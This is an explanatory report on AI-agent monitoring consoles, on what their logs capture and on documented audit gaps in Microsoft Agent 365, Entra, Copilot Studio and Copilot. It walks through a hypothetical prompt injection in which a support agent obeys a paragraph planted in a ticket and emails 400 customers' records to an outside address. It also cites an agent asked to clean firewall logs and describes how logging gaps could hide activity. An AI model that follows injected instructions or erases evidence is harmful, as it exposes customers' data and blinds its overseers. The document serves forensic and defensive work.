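# Monitoring consoles for AI agents: what they log and what an investigation needs

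## What an agent console records, and when a log is too coarse

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a task, and the model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that searches a database or sends email. The software carries out the request and gives the model the result, and the loop repeats. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and handle invoices. A large company can soon have hundreds of them, built by different teams on different products. Cloud platforms now sell a single interface, called a console, where staff can list the agents, watch them and switch them off.

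When an agent does damage, investigators can work out what happened only from the records that the console and surrounding systems kept. Whether those records are good enough depends on where in the agent's loop each one originates.

### How a tool call travels

The model only produces text, which the agent's software uses to make requests to services such as databases and mailboxes. At each turn the software sends the model a block of text called the context, which holds the standing instructions, the user's request, the exchange so far and a description of each available tool. The model returns a short structured passage that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a query of the customer table for the region "north". The software parses that passage, may check it against a rule or ask a person to approve it, then attaches a credential and sends the request, often through a gateway,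 an intermediary that many agents share. The receiving service checks the credential, does the work and returns a result, which the software adds to the context before it calls the model again.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the same loop and notes that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model many times. It also lists the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to find and use outside tools, among the relevant standards.

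Tool results enter the same context as an agent's instructions, so the agent can wrongly follow text in a web page or a customer's letter as a command. This well-known weakness is called prompt injection. The service that receives the agent's request cannot detect the injection, because the request is well-formed, carries a valid credential, and looks the same whether the user wanted it or a stranger's letter prompted it.

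### What a control plane does

The control plane is the layer of a platform that registers, configures, authorizes and monitors agents. The agents do their work in a separate layer, the data plane. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* makes the same distinction. Staff view and use the control plane through the console.

An agent console keeps an inventory of agents, with their owners and versions. It also gives each agent its own account or key, limits which tools and data the agent may reach, monitors it as it runs, and keeps records for later audit. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries cover inventory and identity. They say developers should build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys, keep a trusted registry, refuse any key missing from it, and regularly compare the registry with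 the agents that are actually running. That comparison is easy to skip, but without it the inventory omits any agent that nobody registered.

Vendors and analysts disagree somewhat about where the control plane should be. IBM puts it in the path of the work, where it routes requests and applies policies before an action runs. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* argues that oversight must be outside the agent's execution loop, so that it still works when the agent or its runtime misbehaves. A gateway that is separate from the agent's own software can satisfy both. The placement affects which records an investigator has. A control plane in the path can log every call it passes or refuses, while one outside the path has only what other components report to it. Neither has a record of calls that an agent makes by another route.

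Forrester describes today's products as early, uneven and mostly confined to their own vendors' ecosystems. One reason, according to its *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack*, is that agents don't yet have an identity that carries over from one platform to another, so companies build each link between systems by hand.

### Capture points

A capture point is a place where a system makes a record. The four capture points for agents are the agent's own software, a gateway, the service the agent calls, and the host machine it runs on.

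*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging methods sit inside the agent's software, where they can collect the prompts, the plan and the order of steps. Fewer methods intercept traffic at a boundary. One tool in the survey, AgentSight, attaches probes to the host's operating system and encryption layer to observe model calls and their effects on the machine without relying on the agent. Boundary records cover activity that the agent's own logger misses, but they carry less of the agent's context, and someone has to match each one to a run afterwards. The survey found only a few methods that combine both approaches.

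Another reason to want both is that the agent's software is the component under suspicion, and an agent with enough access can damage the evidence. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a hypothetical update agent with broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both tasks. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs.

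### Four levels of record

The coarsest level of logging covers administrative events, such as publishing an agent, changing its instructions, or giving it access to a mailbox. The control plane writes these records, and administrators and compliance staff read them.

A service-call event records which account called which service, when, and whether the call succeeded. The service or a gateway generates the event. The usual readers are security teams, who often collect these events from many systems into one search tool.

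A trace is the linked record of one run. It consists of spans, which are timed steps such as model calls or tool calls, and each span points to the step that triggered it. The agent's software usually produces the trace, and the engineers who maintain the agent use it to find slow or failing steps. How much a span contains depends on the attributes its format defines and on what the operator has switched on.

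The transcript is the full text of a run: instructions, model output, tool arguments, and tool results. The agent's software also produces this record. Developers read transcripts when an agent behaves oddly, and investigators read them after an incident if someone saved them.

Redpanda's commercial console divides these records between an audit log and transcripts. Each row of the log, as described in the manual page *Review the Audit Log*, gives the time, actor, action, resource and outcome. If an agent made the call, the row shows both the agent's name and the identity accountable for it. The page recommends the log for finding out who attempted an action and which policy allowed or stopped it, and the transcripts for model turns, tool calls, errors and timing. According to the page, an investigation may need both, and an empty field does not mean that nothing happened.

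### A support agent sends out 400 records

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent that can read tickets, query the customer table and send email. It has the permissions of whichever employee starts it, an arrangement called delegated identity. An employee asks it to clear the overnight queue.

One ticket contains a complaint about a late parcel, followed by a paragraph addressed to the assistant. The paragraph contains a claim that a compliance review needs the contact details of every customer in the northern region, and an instruction to send them to an outside address before replying. The agent's software fetches the ticket and adds its text to the context. The model generates a call to query the customer table with the region set to north, which returns 400 rows. It then generates a call to email the outside address with the rows attached, and the mail service accepts the email. Finally,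 the model writes an apology about the parcel, and the agent closes the ticket.

Nothing failed. No login bounced, no policy refused anything, and every call came from an account with the right to make it. A week later customers begin to report fraudulent phone calls, and an investigator has six questions:

1. Which agent acted, and in which version?
2. For whom was it acting?
3. What did it read?
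4. What did it do, and with which arguments?
5. What data left the company?
6. Who or what permitted it?

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar list from a designer's perspective. It recommends logging the intent behind a call, the authorisation in force, the tool's inputs and outputs, the chain of delegation at that moment, the policy decision, and links showing where data came from. According to the paper, these links take the most resources to record and search.

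| Question | Administrative event | Service-call event | Trace | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version? | Which versions were live that day, but not which one took the ticket | Only if the agent has its own identity; seldom the version | Yes, if spans carry name and version | Indirectly, by matching its instructions to a version |
| Acting for whom? | The agent's owner, not that day's user | The account used, which may hide the agent | Yes, if spans carry the user's identity | The request itself, but no proof of who typed it |
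| What did it read? | No | That it opened a ticket, not the ticket's text | The order of reads; the text only with content capture on | Yes, including the injected paragraph |
| What did it do, with which arguments? | No | The calls; arguments only if the service logs them | The sequence; arguments only with content capture on | Yes, as the agent submitted them |
| What data left? | No | Recipient, time and perhaps size, from the mail service | That the send step succeeded | The rows and the message, but no proof of dispatch |
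| Who or what permitted it? | The standing permission and who granted it | Allowed or denied, sometimes with the policy | An approval step, if the software records one | Any approval given in the conversation |

No column is enough alone. The transcript is most useful for the third and fourth questions, but a name in it is only text, whereas the service checked the credential it received. Answering the fifth question requires both the transcript, which contains the 400 rows, and the mail service's log, which is the only record that confirms the message went out.

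A transcript also mixes evidence of different strengths. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of forensic work on agent logs, points out that a tool log can establish the argument an agent submitted and the result that came back. The agent's explanation establishes only what the agent said. If the agent wrote that it was "completing the compliance review", the investigator does not yet know why the export happened.

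The same study suggests a more reliable test. Its audit takes a literal string from a suspicious action, checks whether the string appears in the user's real request, and finds the earlier outside material that contains it. Here the string would be the outside email address, which the employee never typed. It first appears in the ticket and next in the arguments of the email call. This does not prove that the ticket caused the export, but the match is hard to explain otherwise, and another reader with the same records can repeat the check.

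*AgentTracer* (2026) tries to automate this kind of search. It works back from an anomalous event to the source of the injection (the ticket) and the call that brought it in (the ticket read). It needs logs that hold the user's request, the agent's reasoning, and the tool records with their results, so it could not work from service-call events alone. It also assumes that the attacker could not alter the logs.

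The agent's part is harder to describe. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, found that an investigator can often use the session's transcript to trace a user request through the agent's reasoning to a tool call. It classifies each action as directly instructed by the user, interpreted from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. None of these categories quite fits an action that the agent took because of an instruction in a stranger's ticket.

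The sixth question has two parts, which people tend to conflate. One is about an administrator's earlier decision to give the agent access to the customer table, and the other is about whether any check allowed this particular query on the morning itself. The agencies' guidance has its own support-ticket scenario, in which the agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions cached at start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components. If a log records "allowed" without the time of the decision and the policy applied, an investigator could not use it to tell a new check from a cached decision.

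### Five ways a log becomes coarse

A log's granularity is how finely it divides activity into events and how much detail it keeps about each. A coarse log shows that something happened but lacks the events, fields or links an investigator needs to reconstruct it. A large log can still be coarse. The agencies warn that agent logs can grow very large while much of their content is repetitive or irrelevant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that even detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence.

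A log is coarse relative to a question. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, work through a case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, produced a report with false information. Its log held the user's task, the research plan, links to the web pages it had read and its requests to the model provider. That was enough for the analyst to rule out an invention by the model and tampered web pages, which left a poisoned document in the knowledge base. It was not enough to identify the function call that had brought the poison in. The source code contained 1,895 candidate calls, the log helped to cut them to 1,518, and the analyst faced hours of reading code. So the same log was adequate for "what kind of attack?" and useless for "which file do we delete?". (The authors limit their work to applications whose code fixes the order of steps.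 Agents that choose their own next step are outside its scope.)

Logs become coarse for five separate reasons, and a fix for one does little for the others.

Sometimes the event is missing from the log. Cai and colleagues observe that developers cannot always foresee which calls will matter in a new kind of attack, and that operators switch off complete logging because it slows the system or raises privacy concerns. The agencies note that tools may also act outside the monitored area. If the retailer's mail tool logs nothing, the only record of the email is the agent's own.

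A log can also record an event but omit a field that investigators need. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, reproduces the federal audit rules in *Audit and Accountability*. A record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. A line reading "09:14, support account, query, customer table, success" arguably comes close to meeting all six requirements, but it would look the same whether the query returned one row or 400. The rules include a control for recording the parameters of queries on personal data, but FedRAMP lists it in none of its baselines. Truncation also removes detail. Redpanda cuts captured bodies at 16 KiB, so if each customer record were a hundred characters long, the log would keep about 160 of the 400. Wang and colleagues found that research systems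 record permissions and reasoning less consistently than inputs and outputs.

The third cause is that the log does not distinguish the actors. Under delegated identity, the query appears under the employee's name, and an investigator who has only the database log may well conclude that the employee stole the data. The agencies also describe attackers working through a trusted agent, which produces audit logs that look legitimate and so delays detection. The remedy is to record both the agent's and the user's identity on every event. Booth and colleagues propose linking actions to the non-human identity and separately tying agents to specific users. They leave open how to bind an agent's action to a human authorisation in a way nobody can later deny.

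Some logs are hard to connect to each other. The ticket system, the database and the mail service may each keep one, but joining the three would take a correlation identifier, a value shared by records in different logs that shows they belong to the same run or request. Without one, the investigator has to match records by time, which may work when there is little activity but fails once the same account is running 40 sessions. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* applies a strict standard to such links. If an agent cites its source as "in-3", the citation identifies an input only when the evidence ties that label to a particular record, and a correct guess is not enough. The problem gets worse when the records are split between companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes affected services that have the harmful actions in their logs while the model vendor holds the account and session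 behind them.

Finally, someone may delete the records too soon. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of incident reporting for agents, points out that manipulated context may exist only briefly, before or during a run, and may be gone after the incident. If the attacker can edit the ticket afterwards, the transcript may be the only copy of the injected paragraph. A retailer that deletes transcripts after three days would have lost that copy before the first customer complained.

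There can be a good reason to delete a log early. The transcript of this run contains the details of 400 customers, so keeping it means keeping a second copy of the leaked data. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes replacing a tool's parameters and outputs in the log with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the content. An investigator who finds a suspect file can then use the hash to confirm that it matches what the agent handled, byte for byte, but can't recover the rows from the hash. If the customer table has since changed and no copy of the export turns up, the retailer will know that the agent sent something but not which 400 people to warn.

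## Microsoft Agent 365 and Entra: telling an agent from its user

In the retailer's case, the query for 400 customers' details ran under an employee's name. To address this kind of confusion, Microsoft gives agents their own accounts in Entra, the directory service that holds the accounts of people and applications in its cloud. It lists those agents in a console called Agent 365. How much this helps an investigator depends on which log they open and whether the agent used its own account for the call in question.

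### What the console covers

Agent 365 went on general sale on 1 May 2026, at 15 dollars per user per month or as part of the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription. Its core is a registry of an organisation's agents, which IT staff view in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Three older products supply much of the security information. Under Microsoft's division of the work, Defender assesses whether an attacker has compromised an agent, Entra assesses risks to the agent's identity, and Purview, the compliance product, assesses risky handling of data.

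Developers have a separate console, the Foundry Control Plane, for agents they build in Microsoft's Foundry or connect to it. It traces each run from end to end, including inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls and outputs. Microsoft describes Agent 365 as the tool for IT and security administrators, who need the registry, access control and policy for every agent in the organisation. Published Foundry agents appear in the Agent 365 registry automatically. After an incident, the security team works in Agent 365, but the record with the tool arguments may be in the Foundry Control Plane.

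It is hard to establish which agents Agent 365 covered at launch. A table in Microsoft's launch announcement, *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, lists agents acting on a user's behalf and agents working behind the scenes with their own access as generally available, and agents that take part in team workflows as in preview. A week later, Heil (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Agent 365* that only agents acting for a user were generally available and that autonomous ones were still in preview. Microsoft's table is the better authority on its own product, but the same announcement also lists agents with their own credentials among the new previews, so Heil's reading is understandable.

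At launch, the registry could import other companies' agents from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, in preview. Customers in an early-access programme could also find OpenClaw, a personal agent that employees install themselves, on Windows devices. By June the import also worked for Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie, but an administrator still had to start each synchronisation manually. Agents created after one synchronisation would not appear in the registry until the next one.

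The range is much wider now. In October, JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026), a Brazilian news report, said Microsoft's tools can discover 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents. Agents from Salesforce, Amazon, Google, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow and UiPath are also getting Entra identities, in a rollout that should finish in December. The feature is in preview and its capabilities vary by platform.

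Registration doesn't guarantee a record of what an agent does. Microsoft's list of partner agents has separate columns for "Registered" and "Observable". In the November announcement, administrators can see what a connected agent was asked, what it did and which tools it called, but only on supported platforms. Heil made a similar point in May about unauthorised agents, which an administrator had to bring under management one by one after Defender had found them. So the 50 million figure is a count of entries in a registry, and nobody should take it as the number of agents whose actions an investigator could reconstruct. (Microsoft has meanwhile changed its own description of the product. A Microsoft (2026) guide to the conference has Agent 365 "evolving from an agentic control plane into an AI observability platform".)

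### Blueprints, identities and user accounts

Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra that handles agents, has three main kinds of object, which Microsoft defines by analogy with older ones.

A blueprint is the template for a kind of agent. It corresponds to an app registration, the entry that defines an application. An agent identity is one instance of that template. It corresponds to a service principal, the account an application uses inside an organisation. Many agent identities can share a blueprint, so the retailer could have one blueprint for its support agent and a separate identity for each region. An agent's user account is an additional account, of the kind a person has, that lets the agent act as a user.

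Entra uses these objects when an agent needs access to a service. Suppose the support agent has delegated access, as in the example. The employee signs in and receives a token, a signed statement of who they are and what they may do. The agent's software sends that token to Entra, which issues another one for the mail service. The new token still represents the employee, so the email request reaches the mail service under the employee's identity.

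If the agent works under its own identity instead, it requests a token for itself, which identifies the agent to the service. The log then shows the agent but not the employee who asked it to clear the queue, so an investigator needs another record that links the two. An agent's user account can also mislead an investigator, because it belongs to software but looks like a colleague's.

*How to Identify AI Agents in Entra Tokens using Facet Claims*, a technical guide, describes extra fields that let a single Entra token identify both the subject (the user) and the actor (the app or agent). The older fields stay the same so that existing software keeps working. The receiving service can use the new fields to tell the user from the agent, but they help an investigator only if the service also logs them.

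### What the logs left out in April 2026

Entra splits its records between several logs. The audit log covers changes to the directory, such as new users and group memberships. The sign-in logs cover authentication, including requests for tokens. The Graph activity logs record calls to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for mail, files and directory data. Purview has a separate unified audit log for activity across Microsoft 365.

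As of April 2026, Microsoft listed as a known issue in the Agent ID preview that audit logs "don't distinguish Agent IDs from other identities". The logs showed a service principal as the actor when an agent identity started an operation, and a user when the agent used its user account. The Graph activity logs also listed agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users.

The logs contained the identifiers but did not show which ones belonged to agents. Microsoft documented two ways to find out.

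1. Take the object ID from the audit record and look it up through Microsoft Graph. The reply has a property called odata.type, and the value that marks an agent identity is "#microsoft.graph.agentIdentity". An ordinary application has a different value.
2. Take the correlation ID, search the sign-in logs for the same value, and read off the identity of whoever was involved.

For the Graph activity logs the documentation offered only a join with the sign-in logs.

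Checking a single suspicious record takes a few minutes, and a script can check thousands. But a lookup shows the directory as it is today, so an agent that someone has since deleted may be harder to classify. The join fails if the sign-in record has expired. Alert rules are also awkward to write, because a rule would have to do the lookup before it could distinguish an agent's burst of activity at 3 a.m. from an employee's.

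Agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool, had a more basic problem. Their makers had to opt in to Agent IDs, and only custom engine agents were eligible. Those agents used the ID to authenticate to the channels where they were published, but not to connectors or tools. A support agent built this way would therefore have queried the customer table and sent the email under some other identity, and a search for its Agent ID would not have found those calls. Heil adds that agents made before the May launch did not get an ID later, so their owners had to rebuild or republish them.

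### Whether the limitation still stands

Some Entra logs identify agents directly. By May 2026, Microsoft's documentation described a new audit log property, agentType. Its value is "notAgentic" for ordinary people and applications, and other values distinguish a blueprint, an agent identity and an agent's user account. Another new property, blueprintId, links an instance to its template. The China cloud edition of the page still listed both properties in September. An investigator with this version of the log can filter for agents instead of looking them up.

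Yet Microsoft's June FAQ on Agent ID still states that audit logs do not distinguish agents "by default", and it repeats the old workaround. The two pages are hard to reconcile fully. The FAQ closely follows the April list, so Microsoft may have carried the wording over. "By default" may also be accurate in a narrower sense, because the log still records the creation of an agent identity as "Add service principal" and the creation of its user account as "Add user". A program that queries the log through Graph receives two of the new values, including the one for agents' user accounts, only if its request includes a special header. Someone who reads the log the way they did last year could still miss the agents.

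According to the June FAQ, the Graph activity logs don't "currently separate" agents from other identities, and telling them apart still requires joining these logs with the sign-in logs. The schema changes Microsoft lists are all to the audit log. The gap in the Graph activity logs matters more for the retailer, because the audit log covers changes to the directory, and the support agent sent an email but changed nothing in the directory.

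The sign-in logs separate agents from users with a record type for agents and, in the September documentation, a filter labelled "Is Agent". Because an agent can sign in with a user's permissions or its own, its entries may be in any of the four sign-in logs. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules, dashboards and alerts do not recognise the new agentType values, so security teams need to update them.

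### What Purview records, and for how long

The Entra logs cover accounts and access, so an investigator who needs the conversation has to go to Purview. Microsoft turns on auditing automatically when someone creates an agent instance for Agent 365. The audit covers the agent's interactions with people, in both directions, and with tools and other agents. An event can include the service where the activity took place and references to the Microsoft 365 files involved, with their sensitivity labels.

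Microsoft's page also says that prompts and responses are "captured in the unified audit log", but their text is stored elsewhere. According to *Control 1.7*, part of a guide to agent governance for US financial firms, which draws on other Microsoft documentation, the audit record for a Copilot interaction has an identifier for each message and a flag for whether it was a prompt. The text is in a hidden part of the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can retrieve it with eDiscovery (the tool for legal searches) or with Purview's data-security tools.

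The same record has fields for the user and the agent's name and version. For each resource the agent opened, it also has a flag that is set to true if Microsoft's detector found an attempted prompt injection. On the retailer's ticket, that flag could save an investigator days. An unset flag proves little, though, because an attack that fooled the agent may also have fooled the detector. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the record gives only the model's provider, so it wouldn't show whether a model update had changed the agent's behaviour.

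Microsoft lists agent-to-tool interactions under Purview auditing, but it lists only exchanges between agents and people under retention and eDiscovery, which keep and search content. A company can therefore expect an event showing that the agent used its mail tool, but it shouldn't count on Purview for a searchable copy of what the agent passed to that tool.

Each record's retention period depends on who or what generated it. The periods below for audit records come from *Control 1.7*, and the rule for message text comes from Microsoft.

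| Record | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Audit records of users' activity | Unified audit log | Up to ten years, with a paid add-on for each user |
| Audit records of service principals, applications and system events | Unified audit log | One year, which the customer can't change |
| Records of some non-Microsoft AI apps, billed by use and off until someone enables them | Unified audit log | 180 days |
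| Text of prompts and responses | The user's mailbox | As long as the company's retention policies require; the longest applies |

An agent with its own identity is easier to tell from its user, but its actions then count as those of a service principal, which the ten-year add-on does not cover, so the one-year limit applies. A brokerage that must keep financial records for six years has to export the records of those actions to its own storage within the year. According to the guide, FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, also expects firms to keep prompts, model state and reasoning chains so that they can reconstruct how an agent reached a conclusion. An exported audit log would meet only part of that expectation.

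The guide warns that when a script searches these records using a record type that does not exist, some versions of Microsoft's search module return zero results instead of an error. An investigator could easily take the empty result as evidence that the agent had done nothing. Earlier drafts of the guide's own instructions used a nonexistent record type.

### The 400 records in Microsoft's logs

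Suppose now that the retailer runs its support agent on Microsoft's products. The tickets are files in SharePoint, the agent sends email through Microsoft Graph, and the customer table is in a database outside Microsoft 365. Suppose also, generously, that the developers have turned on full tracing in Foundry and that the agent's Purview records have the fields described above.

The investigator starts from the Purview record of the morning's run. A join here is one match between that record and another source, or between two other sources.

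| Question | What the logs provide | Joins |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version? | Both, in the Purview record | None |
| Acting for whom? | The employee's user ID, in the same record | None |
| What did it read? | A reference to the ticket; the injected paragraph is in the file or the trace | One |
| What did it do, with which arguments? | Events for the tool calls; the arguments are in the Foundry trace | One |
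| What data left? | The request to send, in the Graph activity log; the sign-in logs to confirm that an agent made it; the mailbox for the message and its 400 rows | Three |
| Who or what permitted it? | The standing permission, in the Entra audit log; the grant of a token, in the sign-in logs; nothing on the query itself | Two, for half an answer |

Two of the six questions can be answered without a join, which is far better than the database log allowed in the original example. The fourth can be answered only from the Foundry trace in the developers' console. Without that trace, the investigator would know that the agent had called a tool but would have to guess that it had asked for the northern region.

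The sixth question is only partly answered because Entra enforces access policies when an agent requests a token for a resource, and the agent can use one token for many calls. If the agent got its token at nine o'clock, the sign-in record shows that it met the policy at nine. When the agent ran the query later, its token was still valid and Entra made no new decision to log, so only the database could have recorded a decision about that query.

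An investigator might instead start with a suspicious email in the Graph activity log. Joining that log to the sign-in logs establishes that the sender was an agent. Linking the email to the Purview record is harder, because the agent identifier that *Control 1.7* describes for Purview is a Copilot Studio code with a prefix, whereas Entra's logs use directory object IDs. The investigator would probably have to match the records by user and time. If the agent ran under its own identity, the Graph log may not name the employee either, leaving only the agent and the time to match on.

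All of this depends on the events being logged, and researchers have found that Microsoft's products do not always log them.

### Why Microsoft built it this way

Microsoft mainly argues that companies can manage agents with "the admin and security workflows your teams already run". Because an agent is a kind of service principal or user, a company can apply its existing access policies, rules against data leaks and legal holds to it. Security staff don't have to learn a separate system, and the company's older software doesn't break. This is a serious advantage for a company with thousands of agents and a small security team.

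Separate identities also help to contain damage. According to the November announcement, a security team can restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps their own access. JC describes another feature that gives an agent only the permissions it needs for a specific task, for a limited time, instead of all the user's permissions. Limiting an agent this way is arguably more useful than logging its actions better. If the retailer had used this feature, a support agent handling parcel complaints might not have been able to query a whole region's customers.

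The drawback is that agents look like whatever Microsoft modelled them on. The security company Red Canary considers being able to tell an agent's identity from a person's or an ordinary application's "foundational to detection and response". Microsoft added this ability to Entra after it had introduced the agents, one log at a time.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, identifies agent activity more directly. In GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, every agent event has a field called actor_is_agent, set to true. Events from an agent session also include the session's identifier, so an investigator can go from a suspicious code change to the run that produced it in one step. GitHub has the easier task because it controls both the agent's session and the log, while an agent with an Entra identity may call services from a dozen companies. Entra's sign-in logs also have a session identifier, which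 *Control 1.7* advises firms to keep so that they can reconstruct an agent's session. But the identifier can connect a sign-in to an email or a database query only if the mail service and the database log it too.

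## Missing audit events in Microsoft Copilot and Copilot Studio

In the summer of 2025, two people outside Microsoft, neither of whom was looking for logging gaps, found that Microsoft's unified audit log did not fully record some actions it should have. Katie Knowles, of the monitoring company Datadog, noticed that records of changes to Copilot Studio agents were missing. Zack Korman, of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read a file for an employee without the log recording which file it was.

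### Four changes that left no record

Microsoft publishes a list of the Copilot Studio agent changes that its audit log records, and says this logging is on by default for every customer. Knowles (2026) reports a test of that list in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*. Her team at Datadog Security Labs had been studying a phishing technique when changes to some agent settings did not produce the expected events.

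The researchers created a new agent, published it, shared it, and changed its settings for authentication and conversation logging. After 30 minutes, the only events in the audit log from these actions were the agent's creation and a general record of calls to the product's API. The researchers allowed 24 hours for late events to arrive, then searched again in Purview and found nothing more, which left four event types on Microsoft's list missing.

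| Change to the agent | September 2025 | Mid-October 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether users must sign in (authentication) | Missing | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |
| Whether and where its conversations are logged | Missing | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |
| Sharing with other users | Missing | Logged | No fault reported |
| Publication of a new version | Missing | Logged | No fault reported |

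Datadog first saw the gap on 29 August 2025, spent a few days confirming it, and reported it on 2 September. Microsoft's security response team reproduced the fault by 15 September, rated it "Important" on 23 September, and had fixed it by 5 October. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, which Microsoft decided was working as intended, and Microsoft changed the documentation to match.

On 13 November Datadog told Microsoft that two of the four events had gone missing again. In December Microsoft said another fix was in development and due by 15 January. On 16 January one of the two events was appearing some of the time. Datadog sent more test data, and on 2 March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. When Knowles published on 10 March, the two events were still not being logged reliably. Neither company appears to have published anything since then that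 establishes whether they are now.

In *Copilot Studio Auditing*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, sachinajjaplar (2026) describes a February test in which the user changed an agent's authentication but found an event for a new icon instead. One forum post is weak evidence, but it raises the possibility that Microsoft's software may sometimes log an event under the wrong name. Event names also differ between sources. By May 2026 Microsoft listed the conversation-logging event as "BotAppInsightsUpdate", while Datadog's searches use a longer name that begins with "BotUpdateOperation-", so an exact search for one would miss the other.

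Datadog sells products that watch for suspicious events in these logs, and Knowles's article recommends them. Microsoft reproduced the original finding, but the evidence for the later relapse comes mostly from Datadog. The relapse is awkward for Datadog to report, though, because two of its own products' rules rely on the unreliable events. Datadog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio agent authentication modified* describes a rule that raises an alert when the authentication event appears, and Datadog's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio Application Insights logging modified* describes one for changes to conversation logging. If Microsoft's software never writes the event, the rule raises no alert, and the customer's screen looks the same as if nothing had been changed.

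### What the gap hid from an investigator

Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and turned off logging of its conversations without either change appearing in the audit log. Purview's own record would not have included the anonymous conversations either because, as Knowles explains, Copilot Studio generates the conversation event for Purview only when the user has signed in.

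Suppose the retailer had built its support agent in Copilot Studio, and customers' details had turned up outside the company that September. The investigator correctly searches the audit log for changes to the agent's access and finds none. If a change was made but not logged, the investigator could wrongly conclude that only employees could have used the agent and accuse one of them of the leak.

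Investigators would still have some evidence. Knowles suggests looking for sign-ins to Copilot Studio, the creation and deletion of agents, and related activity in the Entra and Graph logs. These records can show who was working in Copilot Studio at the time, which narrows the list of suspects, but they don't show what anyone changed. The agent's current settings might also help, unless the attacker had restored the original ones.

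Nobody outside Microsoft knows when the gap began. Datadog's dates start on the day its team noticed it, and Knowles treats earlier activity as exposed too. A company investigating an incident from June 2025 therefore can't tell whether its logging was working.

Other events are missing because Microsoft had not yet built the logging or had left them out of its scope. An investigator's search for them comes back empty, just as it would if the logging had malfunctioned. According to a Microsoft notice (2025), logging of administrators' actions on Copilot agents, such as blocking or deploying one in the Microsoft 365 admin center, rolled out between late October and mid-November 2025. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* reports that, in a February 2026 test, the new logging covered only Copilot Studio agents. Blocking one of Microsoft's prebuilt agents or a SharePoint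 agent through Agent 365 left nothing in the log. Microsoft also excludes some channels from its logging of conversations with Copilot Studio agents, and that logging is not available to customers in its FedRAMP environment.

### Files missing from Copilot's records

When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log records an interaction with Copilot rather than an ordinary file access by that employee. Microsoft said in July 2025 that this record should list the files used.

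On 4 July Korman was generating such records to test his own product when he noticed they were unreliable. He then found that users could cause the omission just by how they worded a request, even for files they had never opened through Copilot. He published the finding in August as Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user may already open, so the flaw gave nobody new access. But it could help someone with legitimate access hide their activity, such as an employee collecting files before leaving for a competitor.

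Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman calls the audit log "empty" in these cases, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that the log contained an event for the interaction but not the file's name. If that is right, the log could still show that the employee had used Copilot on Friday afternoon, but not that Copilot had read them the customer list, and a search for that file's name would have found nothing.

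Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it, so its existence is not in serious doubt. Office 365 for IT Pros then independently tested a request of the kind that had caused the omission. The new audit record listed the files, and the copy of the interaction in the user's mailbox now contained a list of files too. This single test in one organisation is decent evidence that the fix worked for that kind of request, but weak evidence about any other.

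The flaw probably existed long before Korman reported it. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reported that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 that attackers could use Copilot to extract data without producing logs. Korman learned of the talk later and believes Bargury had disclosed the same problem.

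### Whether Microsoft should have told its customers

Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August 2025 and that he could publish the next day. He asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft answered that it issues CVEs when customers must act to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically.

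That answer didn't match Microsoft's policy. In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would start publishing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, whether or not customers needed to act (quoted in TechBriefly, 2025). When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft gave a different reason: it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman accepts that this is consistent with the policy, though he thinks the policy is wrong. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the problem to customers.

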